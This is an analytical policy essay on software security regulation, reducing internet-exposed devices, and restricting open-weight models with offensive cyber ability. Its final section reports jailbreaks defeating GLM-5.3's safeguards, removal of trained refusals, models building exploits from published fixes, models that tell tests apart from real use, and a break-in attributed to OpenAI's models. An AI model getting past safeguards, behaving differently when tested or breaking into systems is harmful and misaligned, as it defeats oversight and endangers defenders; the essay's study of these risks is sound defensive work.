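**Voluntary pledges.** CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies, including Microsoft and Google, according to GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge*. Signers promise to work in good faith for one year toward seven goals, including wider use of multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and fewer default passwords. If a company makes no measurable progress, CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* only encourages it to explain why.

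Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025 that CISA had wanted firmer commitments in its pledge but softened them after companies objected. By that month, more than 250 companies had signed, and the two officials running the program were leaving the government. Jack Cable, a third senior adviser, had already left. Companies kept signing, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Bright Defense, gives a total of 367 in June 2026.

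These totals do not show whether products became safer. Halfway through the first year, Cable said the pledge had "exceeded expectations," according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, but he was helping to run it. The companies write their own progress reports, and the pledge does not require an outside check. Many of the first signers had large security teams and might have made the same changes anyway. A fair test would count exploited flaws of the kinds the pledge targets, before and after signing, and compare signers with similar companies that did not sign.

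The UK's Software Security Code of Practice, published in 2025, is also voluntary. It sets out principles for companies that sell software to other organizations, from secure development to telling customers when support will end.

From 2022, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required federal agencies to obtain a statement from software suppliers that they followed certain secure development practices. A standard form for the statement followed in March 2024. If a supplier could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the product (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

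OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. SAFECode found that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements already. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too few practices.

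OMB has a better case on "unproven," since a signed form does not show that a product has fewer flaws. But OMB replaced the form with agency discretion, which is no better proven. The policy lasted less than four years because it rested on memos that a new administration could cancel. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the policy into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

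The UK's product security law has applied since April 29, 2024, to consumer products that connect to a network, such as cameras and smart speakers. It turns three points from an earlier voluntary code into requirements. Makers must not use universal default passwords, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state a minimum support period. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A regulator can check all three requirements by buying a device and reading the maker's website, so it could publish compliance rates every year at little cost.

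The EU's Act covers far more, applying to nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever the maker is based. Exceptions include medical devices, cars, and software that people use only through a browser, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are already using:

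1. Within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, the maker sends an early warning to a national response team, and usually to ENISA at the same time.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the flaw and what users can do about it.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or workaround, it sends a final report.

Makers must also report severe security incidents, such as an attacker getting malicious code into a product. The deadlines are the same, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. In both cases the maker must tell affected users. The duty covers products already on sale and those whose support has ended. The 24 hours begin once a first assessment makes it reasonably certain that attackers are using a flaw in the maker's own product. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* gives the example of a customer who reports data theft at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon. If the ticket goes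 unanswered all weekend, a report on Monday may already be late.

Reporting has drawbacks. Companies must fill in a web form by hand, and choosing the wrong country's team can invalidate the report (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The engineers who write the notice are often the ones trying to fix the flaw (Jones, *Cyber resilience reporting*). The platform is also a target because it collects details of flaws that attackers are using and makers have not yet fixed. The Act limits the risk of leaks by letting national teams delay passing on sensitive reports.

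The other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Makers will then have to design products securely, fix flaws without delay and list the main components of their software. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a product off the market and buy products under a cover identity to inspect them.

Products sold before that date are exempt from these duties unless the maker substantially modifies them, so the Act will do little for equipment already in use. Rules for operators of old equipment are a separate measure. The first open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra may also appear before that date.

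The technical standards are late too. Makers of most products may assess their own compliance, but makers of operating systems, browsers and routers may do so only if they follow an approved standard. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme*, a sponsored article, reports that the European standards body ETSI had finished 17 final drafts in August 2026, with some consultations running into November. It raises the question of whether the EU will have to postpone the Act. As of November 25, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave the Act's original date.

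No study can yet show how the Act's main requirements affect product security, because they have not taken effect. The Commission must report on the reporting platform by September 2028 and on the whole Act by December 2030.

**Liability.** Under liability rules, people harmed by insecure software can claim compensation from its maker without waiting for a regulator to act. Software makers usually try to exclude such claims in their licenses. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law to limit those exclusions and shield companies that follow secure practices from liability, but Congress did not pass one during Biden's term.

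The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving negligence, and a missing security update can count as a defect. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses, so a hospital that loses a week's income to ransomware would need another legal route. The directive is too new for court decisions to show whether it changes what software makers do. Proving which flaw let an attacker in may be the hardest part of many claims. The Cyber Resilience Act could help because it requires products to record security-related activity where the risks justify it.

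### What AI changes

AI makes it cheaper to check a product for security flaws. A regulator could run searches like those of OpenAI and Cloudflare during an inspection, although it often won't have the source code. Large buyers could ask suppliers for the results of such a search instead of a signed form.

AI also gives makers more flaws to handle, but it should add less to their reporting than to their repairs. Under the EU's Act, makers have to report a flaw only once attackers are using it. In Mosk's study, the Glasswing firms' disclosures roughly doubled, but attackers still used about one flaw per firm every two months. A few large firms would probably file most of the reports.

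The Act may also discourage makers from searching for flaws. From December 2027, a product must go on sale without known exploitable flaws. A maker that finds 500 with a strong model must deal with them before selling the product, while a competitor that never looked can keep selling. The Act's requirement for "effective and regular tests" could close this gap if regulators treat tests as ineffective when they miss flaws that a widely available model would find. The delayed standards would be a good place to specify this.

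AI now also writes some of the code, and estimates of how secure that code is differ widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a set of tests in which 45 percent of samples failed, and newer or larger models did no better. It also cites a scan of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI, in which 12.1 percent contained a detectable flaw. The two figures are not directly comparable because security tests usually involve tasks where mistakes are easy to make, while ordinary files include a lot of code with no security role. Scanners also miss some flaws.

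Neither figure shows whether people would have done better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that direct comparisons of human and AI code security are still narrow. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment with early AI assistants in which people using them wrote less secure code than people without them, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the finding about overconfidence may hold up longer than the finding about code security.

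*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 security-related code changes proposed by AI agents. The most common problem was inefficient text matching, which an attacker can use to slow a program to a halt. The scan also often found injection flaws, which attackers frequently exploit. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) studied the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects. An attacker or defender who learns one such pattern can search for it in other projects. The study also found that flaws introduced by AI lasted longer where human review was shallow.

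Even if AI code is no worse per line, a company that uses AI to write twice as much code will probably ship about twice as many new flaws unless it also checks more. Companies could measure whether AI code is worse the way Google compared Rust with C++, by counting the flaws later found in AI-written and human-written changes of similar size and purpose. Under EU law, the maker is responsible for the product whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

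### Objections

Small firms may struggle with the cost, and the EU's Act does not exempt them. It does spare them fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* lists training, testing support and possibly simpler paperwork as help for them. Lipner's reply about the US form applies less to small firms, because a company with five employees rarely has a mature security program. Its largest cost is probably providing years of updates, but its customers rely on those updates for much of their protection. Governments that want to help small makers could therefore pay for shared testing and update services rather than shorten the support period.

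Open-source developers worry about duties they cannot afford to meet. The Act exempts open-source software that nobody monetizes, and foundations that support commercially used projects have lighter duties and face no fines. Companies that put open-source code in their products must check it, report its flaws to the maintainers and share any fix they write. This could give maintainers the patches they need, or only more reports to handle. Regulators can find out by asking companies how many of their reports included a fix.

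The complaint about box-ticking is the hardest to answer, because most makers will assess their own products. Inspections and fines help only if authorities look at results as well as documents. Useful measures include the share of inspected products with known exploitable flaws, the time from a report to an update, and the share of devices that have installed the update after 30 days. Even a maker that does well on the first two measures can't protect a device its owner has forgotten about. Jones advises owners to find out which of their machines run an affected product, and who is responsible for fixing them, before a warning arrives.

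## Removing exposed systems and unsupported devices from the internet

The owner of a forgotten device can often protect it by disconnecting it from the internet, without a patch or other help from its maker. Taking a service off the internet stops strangers from trying the factory password or reaching any of the service's flaws, including those nobody has found yet, whereas fixing a bug closes only one known flaw. Attackers also can't learn where a flaw is from the disconnection, as they can from a patch.

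An attacker who enters the network another way, for example with an employee's stolen password, can still reach a device that has been disconnected from the internet. Some services, such as a public website, have to stay reachable. The aim, which security staff call attack-surface reduction, is to expose as few systems as possible and look after those that remain exposed closely.

### Why attackers start with edge devices

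An edge device, such as a router, firewall or VPN gateway (which gives remote staff an encrypted connection), sits between a network and the internet. It has to handle traffic from strangers, so attackers can reach it from anywhere. Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*, which reprints CISA's reasoning, adds that these devices reach far into a network and often connect to the systems that control who may log in.

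In November 2026, attackers used an AI assistant to exploit a flaw in Cisco Expressway, a gateway for voice and video calls, according to the Russian security firm F6, cited in AndreyEx's *CISA сообщает, что критическая уязвимость Cisco RCE активно используется в атаках*. They took over two internet-facing devices, used one to reach two more inside the organization's network, and began preparing tools to steal passwords. The claim that they used AI relies on F6's account, but CISA also listed the flaw as exploited.

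Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20 percent of the breaches it studied. Edge devices and VPNs were the targets in 22 percent of those cases, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Those attacks account for only about 4 percent of all breaches, but that figure excludes attackers who logged in to the same devices with stolen passwords. Owners fully fixed about 54 percent of the edge flaws within the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

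Unsupported devices are worse than other exposed systems because any flaw found after support ends stays open for as long as the device is in service. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) counts a device as unsupported once its maker stops checking it for defects and issuing fixes. AI probably makes these devices better targets, because a model can search their old firmware (the software built into a device) for flaws that will stay exploitable.

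### What CISA orders agencies to do

CISA can issue binding operational directives (BODs), which US federal civilian agencies must follow. Together, these directives set out a procedure that any organization could copy.

1. List what is exposed. BOD 26-04, from June 2026, requires agencies to tag every system that the public can reach and to confirm their internet addresses and domain names every quarter, according to CISA (2026).
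2. Take management pages off the internet. Administrators use these pages to change a device's settings. Under BOD 23-02, from 2023, an agency has 14 days after finding such a page, or hearing of it from CISA, to remove it from the internet or put a separate access check in front of it.
3. Replace devices that no longer get updates. BOD 26-02, issued on February 5, 2026, covers unsupported edge devices.
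4. Fix what has to stay exposed. BOD 26-04 sets deadlines using four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them control of the system. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, CyberScoop reports. In some cases it must also check whether anyone broke in before the patch.
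5. Scan again. CISA scans agencies' systems from outside. CISA's *BOD 19-02*, the 2019 order that BOD 26-04 updates, told agencies to take the scanners' addresses off their block lists.

The three-day deadline is already in use. On September 16, 2026, Cisco disclosed a maximum-severity flaw in a product that controls who may join a network, and agencies had until September 19 to fix exposed systems, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*.

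BOD 26-02 works more slowly because agencies have to buy and install new equipment. The table combines the requirements listed in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* with the calendar dates from Cisco and others.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Update unsupported software to a supported version, if one exists and the update would not disrupt a critical function |
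| May 5, 2026 | Report every device they have that is on CISA's list of unsupported edge devices |
| February 5, 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended, and list all other edge devices that are unsupported or will be within 12 months |
| August 5, 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| February 5, 2028 | Have a process that keeps finding such devices and retires them before support ends |

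Sources disagree about the February 2027 step. Cisco, which sells replacement equipment, describes it as the date to begin removing devices. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describe it as the deadline for finishing the removal.

The directive exempts operational technology (equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumps) and cloud services approved through the government's FedRAMP program. These cloud services may still contain old devices. In October 2025, during an emergency involving F5 network equipment, FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) asked cloud providers to look for affected products, including any F5 hardware past its support date.

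Agencies bear most of the replacement cost. CISA's device list is not public, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* (2026), so other organizations have to look up each maker's end-of-support dates themselves.

### What earlier orders achieved

In 2021 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the flaws on its list of exploited flaws by set dates. Two years later CISA said agencies were fixing listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Agencies would probably have hurried to fix many of these flaws anyway, so the order may explain only part of the difference. The order required progress reports but did not penalize agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

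Progress on old equipment is less evident. CISA's *BOD 16-02* (2016) addressed threats to network devices, and OMB policy already directed agencies to phase out unsupported systems "as rapidly as possible." In 2026, CISA still described the threat to agencies running unsupported edge devices as "substantial and constant."

One reason is that many agencies do not know everything they own. OMB told them to complete inventories of their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 15 of 22 agencies had an inventory and only seven met all the requirements. In December 2024, only three had an inventory, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). The housing department found more than 160 devices that its old system had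 missed. NASA warned that searching for devices by sending them queries can disrupt sensitive equipment.

BOD 26-02 could fail in the same way, since an agency can meet every deadline for the devices it knows about and still have others online. To show whether this is happening, CISA could publish a quarterly count of the unsupported devices that its outside scans found and agencies had not reported. It should also publish how many devices agencies kept under the exception for critical functions, because a temporary exception can easily become permanent.

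### Organizations that no directive binds

CISA's directives do not bind companies, state and local governments, or utilities. CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local partners and infrastructure operators to adopt BOD 26-04, AFCEA reports. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026) relayed the edge-device order to water utilities the day CISA issued it. Allied governments give similar advice. The UK's NCSC co-published CISA's fact sheet on unsupported devices, which links to Australian guidance on edge devices and old IT systems.

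In July 2026, attackers hit more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. They typically targeted programmable logic controllers, small computers that run pumps and valves, which utilities had connected directly to cellular modems. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the attackers locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and some issued boil-water notices.

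Disconnecting the controllers would probably have stopped most of these attacks, which didn't seem to need sophisticated techniques. Patching would have done little if the attackers were logging in with factory passwords, as one industry executive suggested in MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. CISA advised utilities to take controllers off the public internet immediately and route remote access through a VPN or other secure gateway. It also warned that routine scans may miss modems that operators, vendors or installers added without recording them.

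AI makes exposed controllers easier to attack. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that five federal agencies had warned of attackers using AI to write working attack scripts for Siemens controllers. Criminals leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a supplier to water utilities, and Calderone fears that attackers could give such documents to a model to build attacks on particular equipment.

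AWWA (2026), the US association of water utilities, wants nationwide minimum security requirements, adjusted to the size and risk of each system. It also says utilities need technical expertise and money. A legal duty would extend the measure to more utilities, but a small one without staff or funds might still be unable to comply.

### A water utility with 40 exposed devices

Suppose a utility finds 40 devices that anyone on the internet can reach, ten of which no longer get updates. Each of the other thirty has two serious flaws made public every year, at least 60 days apart. The utility takes 60 days to install a fix, so each of these devices is open to a known attack for 120 days a year. Each unsupported device already has a flaw that nobody will fix, so it is open all year.

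The manager could replace the ten old devices, install fixes within three days instead of 60, or do both. The manager could also take all 40 devices off the internet and put them behind two new gateways, 20 behind each. The table adds up the days each device is open. When a gateway has an unfixed flaw, the table counts all 20 devices behind it as open. This overstates the risk, because an attacker would still have to get past the devices' own passwords.

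| Choice | Calculation | Device-days open per year |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 30 × 120 + 10 × 365 | 7,250 |
| Replace the ten, patch in 60 days | 40 × 120 | 4,800 |
| Keep the ten, patch the rest in 3 days | 30 × 6 + 10 × 365 | 3,830 |
| Replace the ten, patch all in 3 days | 40 × 6 | 240 |
| Two gateways, patched in 60 days | 2 × 120 × 20 | 4,800 |
| Two gateways, patched in 3 days | 2 × 6 × 20 | 240 |

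Faster patching helps more than replacement here only because the utility was slow to patch. If it already installed fixes in less than about 48 days, replacing the ten devices would help more. The gateways help as much as replacement and fast patching combined, and staff have to patch only two devices quickly instead of 40. But a gateway is an edge device too, so a utility that installs one and then neglects it gains much less.

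The utility should therefore start with the gateways and make someone responsible for patching them within three days. If any of the ten unsupported devices is a router or firewall that must stay at the edge, the utility should replace it immediately. Replacing old controllers behind the gateways can wait for the next budget, although anyone who gets inside the network could still attack them.

Before buying anything, the manager should ask installers about other connections and check the utility's cellular bills for modems that nobody listed. After the change, an outside scan should find only the two gateways. If it finds a third device, someone probably missed a modem or added a new one.

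### Closing off code inside a program

Developers can apply the same idea to the parts of a program that strangers can reach. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude examined 25 open-source projects and found 493 issues of unnecessary exposure, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*. Some were features reachable by default for no good reason, and others involved complicated code that ran before the program checked who was connecting. All 11 projects that meant to reserve functions for logged-in users had accidentally left code reachable by others, though Anthropic said that none of these findings was immediately exploitable on its own.

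The study also found 162 security-sensitive combinations of settings that programs accepted without warning or documentation of their joint effect. In 94 of them, one setting silently disabled a security control. For example, an administrator might block a computer by name. To apply the rule, the server has to look up the name for each connecting computer's numeric address. If another setting turns off these lookups, the server compares the blocked name with the numeric address, finds no match and lets the blocked computer in. Four unrelated projects had this problem.

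The clearest result came from OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Anyone who connected could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new type of digital signature, even when the administrator had excluded that type, because the program processed a visitor's key before checking whether it allowed that type. OpenSSH 10.5 moved the check earlier, but Claude found two ways around it, including misstating the key's type. Version 10.6 put the checks inside the code that reads the key. The changes cut the code reachable before login by roughly a fifth in a standard build.

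On servers that exclude the feature, a flaw in those 4,500 lines would no longer give a stranger a way in. Excluding a fifth of the code does not mean a fifth fewer attacks, because flaws are not spread evenly and the excluded code may have held none. For each proposed default change, Anthropic runs the project's own tests and a separate test suite on the old and new versions and requires identical results. A person reviews changes that would alter behavior under other settings.

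Anthropic is adding the method to its OSS Scanner, so maintainers will have more proposed changes to review. Operators can do some of the work without maintainers by turning off features that nobody uses, such as old protocols and dashboards. Anthropic says Claude can find these features by comparing a system's activity logs with its settings.

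## Restricting open-weight models that can attack

Limiting open-weight models is meant to delay attackers' access to strong attack tools, giving defenders more time to prepare. Disconnecting devices and turning off unused features instead leaves attackers with fewer places to attack. Limiting these models is unusually controversial because defenders download them too.

### What publishing the weights changes

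Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights, or parameters, of their strongest models private, so they can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw a model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently. Nobody can recall the copies or see what people do with them on their own machines. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model.

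The strongest test case so far is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two earlier Chinese models.

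Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

### Options, from mild to strict

| Option | Who would enforce it | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer or a government testing body | The weights before publication, and an agreed consequence for a bad result |
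| Delayed release | The developer or a regulator | Defenders who use the wait, and rivals who also wait |
| Leaving attack material out of training | The developer, with outside tests | Evidence that further training does not restore the ability |
| Withholding weights above a threshold | The developer or a regulator | A test that defines the threshold, and protection against theft |
| Licensing or export rules | Governments | Power over the developer before it publishes |

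Testing is the mildest option because it gives defenders more time only if a bad result leads to a delayed or refused release. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, weeks after the weights became public, so the result could warn defenders but not change the release. A useful test would also have to cover the model as attackers would use it, with its refusals removed and extra training added. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. With a closed model, the developer can correct such a mistake after release.

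Z.ai briefly delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it reviewed the model's security and warned organizations about flaws in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A longer delay would give defenders time to run the model on their own code, through vetted access like the closed companies offer. But it would hurt the developer a lot. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, so after a six-month wait it would probably be publishing a model it had already replaced.

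Developers can also try to make the model worse at attacking. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. One way is to remove attack material, such as exploit code, from the training data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method eliminates the risk.

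Filtering training data probably works better for removing facts than skills. A model that has never seen an exploit may still find the flaw behind it, because finding flaws depends largely on understanding code, an ability customers pay for. An attacker can also supply the missing material later. Filtering may hurt defenders too, since they also need exploits. The new Chinese models reportedly defend better while attacking less well, but it is not clear how anyone measured this. An outside tester could spend a fixed sum on retraining the published model and then retest its attack skill. If the skill returns for a few thousand dollars, the filtering has failed.

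Withholding the weights is a firmer barrier. Alibaba did this with the latest version of its flagship Qwen model, so users can no longer download the full version and customize it. Concern about attacks may not be the only motive, because a company that sells access to its model earns more if nobody can run it for free.

The threshold for withholding a model's weights should be above the attack capability of the best model already published. If a new model is no better at attacking than GLM-5.3, which is already public, withholding it doesn't hinder attackers and deprives defenders of a tool. One careless release of a stronger model therefore raises the threshold for every developer.

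Export rules are the strictest option, and the US government has already tried one on closed models. The Commerce Department's directive of June 12, 2026, required a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic turned both models off worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The order took effect quickly only because Anthropic could turn the models off, which nobody can do with published weights.

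Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. The clearest point is before the developer publishes the model. A ban on using a published model is much weaker, because it would stop an American hospital from running GLM-5.3 but do little to stop a criminal who is already breaking the law.

### How many months a restriction buys

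Several groups have measured how long open models take to catch up by matching them with older closed models of similar skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates, including some for general ability based on an index of many tests. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. The newest estimate for cyber skill is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

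| Open models | Skill measured | Months behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, October 2025 | General | About 3 | Epoch AI |
| Best available, from January 2026 | General | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| Tested by April 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 | Lyptus Research |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Barry |

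A reasonable working estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by half a year in cyber skill. AISI thinks the gap has narrowed since 2025. Barry's higher figure doesn't contradict that, because Epoch AI uses different tests. The lower end of AISI's range comes from the short tasks. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

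The true gap could be larger or smaller. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open models for private tests, and a poor setup can make a model look weaker. AISI also probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

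Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about four months later. Fasano and colleagues write that models of similar ability "have now arrived," which would mean Mythos Preview had a head start of about four months. But on Barry's figures, GLM-5.3 in August matched closed models from about January or February, before Mythos Preview, so the head start had not yet ended. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a rival's free model, so four months is best treated as the minimum.

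The head start was also shorter against some attackers. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The head start lasts longer against attackers who have only a home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. Until then, attackers who want the strongest open models have to buy or rent servers, and a company that rents them out can at least see who its customers are.

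Six months is plenty of time for a company like Cloudflare, which gets its most urgent fixes onto live systems in five days, but it is too short for much open-source software. After seven months, open-source maintainers were known to have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### If Chinese developers do not take part

A rule that makes open-weight developers wait would lengthen this lead only if it delayed the developer that would otherwise publish first. For each developer, let m be the number of months it needs to match a new closed model and d the number of months the rule makes it wait.

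lead time = the smallest value of m + d among all open-weight developers

Suppose Chinese developers match a new closed model after 6 months and the best open developer elsewhere takes 9. The 6-month figure is close to the measurements above, and the 9-month figure is only an illustration. The table shows the effect of a six-month delay.

| Who has to wait | Chinese model appears | Other model appears | Lead time | Gain |
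|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 6 | Month 9 | 6 months | None |
| Developers outside China | Month 6 | Month 15 | 6 months | None |
| Chinese developers | Month 12 | Month 9 | 9 months | 3 months |
| Everyone | Month 12 | Month 15 | 12 months | 6 months |

American or European rules that bind only local developers give defenders no extra time while the best open models are Chinese. A Chinese rule would give them some, even if no other country joined. But one strong Chinese developer that ignored it would cut defenders' lead back to 6 months, even if Alibaba and Tencent complied. A permanent ban on publishing these models has the same limit, because attackers would wait for the first developer outside the ban to publish one.

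Just Security concludes that safeguards can work only if they cover Chinese open models too, which will take regulation and negotiation. Chinese companies have kept up partly by distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. American companies could lengthen the wait without China's agreement by making distillation harder. Each month this added to m would add a month to the lead, as long as no developer elsewhere caught up first. Nobody appears to have measured how many months that would be.

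Governments could check whether a restriction is working by repeating AISI's comparison every six months. If the gap between open and closed models grew in cyber ability but stayed the same in general ability, the restriction would be the more likely cause. A wider cyber gap alone would prove little, because closed models may have improved faster overall.

### What defenders would lose

Some defenders cannot send their data to an AI company. A bank may have promised customers that their records will stay on its own machines, and an agency may have code it is not allowed to share. These defenders can run an open model on their own hardware, adapt it to their systems, and keep using the same version for as long as they like.

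Open models are also cheaper. At list prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The V4-Pro run also achieved the least, so short tasks make a fairer comparison. On those that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The lower price could let a small security team scan its code every week instead of once a year, but attackers pay the lower price too.

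The third reason is that closed models sometimes refuse security work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Vetted-access programs have since removed some of these refusals, but only for approved users.

Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their security firm, Hacktron, found explicit refusals easier to handle than hidden limits, which make a closed model perform worse without any notice to the user. They ran eight models in the same bug-finding system on a small web application whose maintainers had recently fixed 15 flaws. The open models found slightly fewer flaws than the best closed ones. This result applies to ordinary web applications, and the researchers did not test harder targets such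 as browsers or operating systems.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues for giving strong tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this overstates the benefit because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both arguments can be right, depending on the defender. Hugging Face could use an open model during an attack, but a hospital with two IT staff probably could not.

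The harm from open models is harder to measure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open model in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical flaws then came in October, including some in PHP and GitLab. He largely stands by his view but writes that he is nervous about it, and he thinks "fine" undersells the disruption for people who did not expect any.

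One quiet month is weak evidence, because attacks can stay hidden for longer, as with the vCenter zero-day. The October flaws are inconclusive too, since defenders also use AI tools to find and publish flaws. Investigations of real break-ins would provide better evidence. CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, but Ding and Anderson do not say whether the hackers could have carried out the attacks without it.

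### Where governments and developers stood at the end of 2026

The US government does not appear to have a general limit on publishing weights, and its voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly excludes open ones. In July, the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which cites the New York Times. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open models, partly because they lower costs, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

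The EU regulates powerful open models but does not ban them. Its AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for models trained with very large amounts of computing. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a model withdrawn from the EU market, but that would do little about copies people have already downloaded. European governments also have a reason to keep open models available, since the June directive showed that the US government can cut off access to closed ones overnight.

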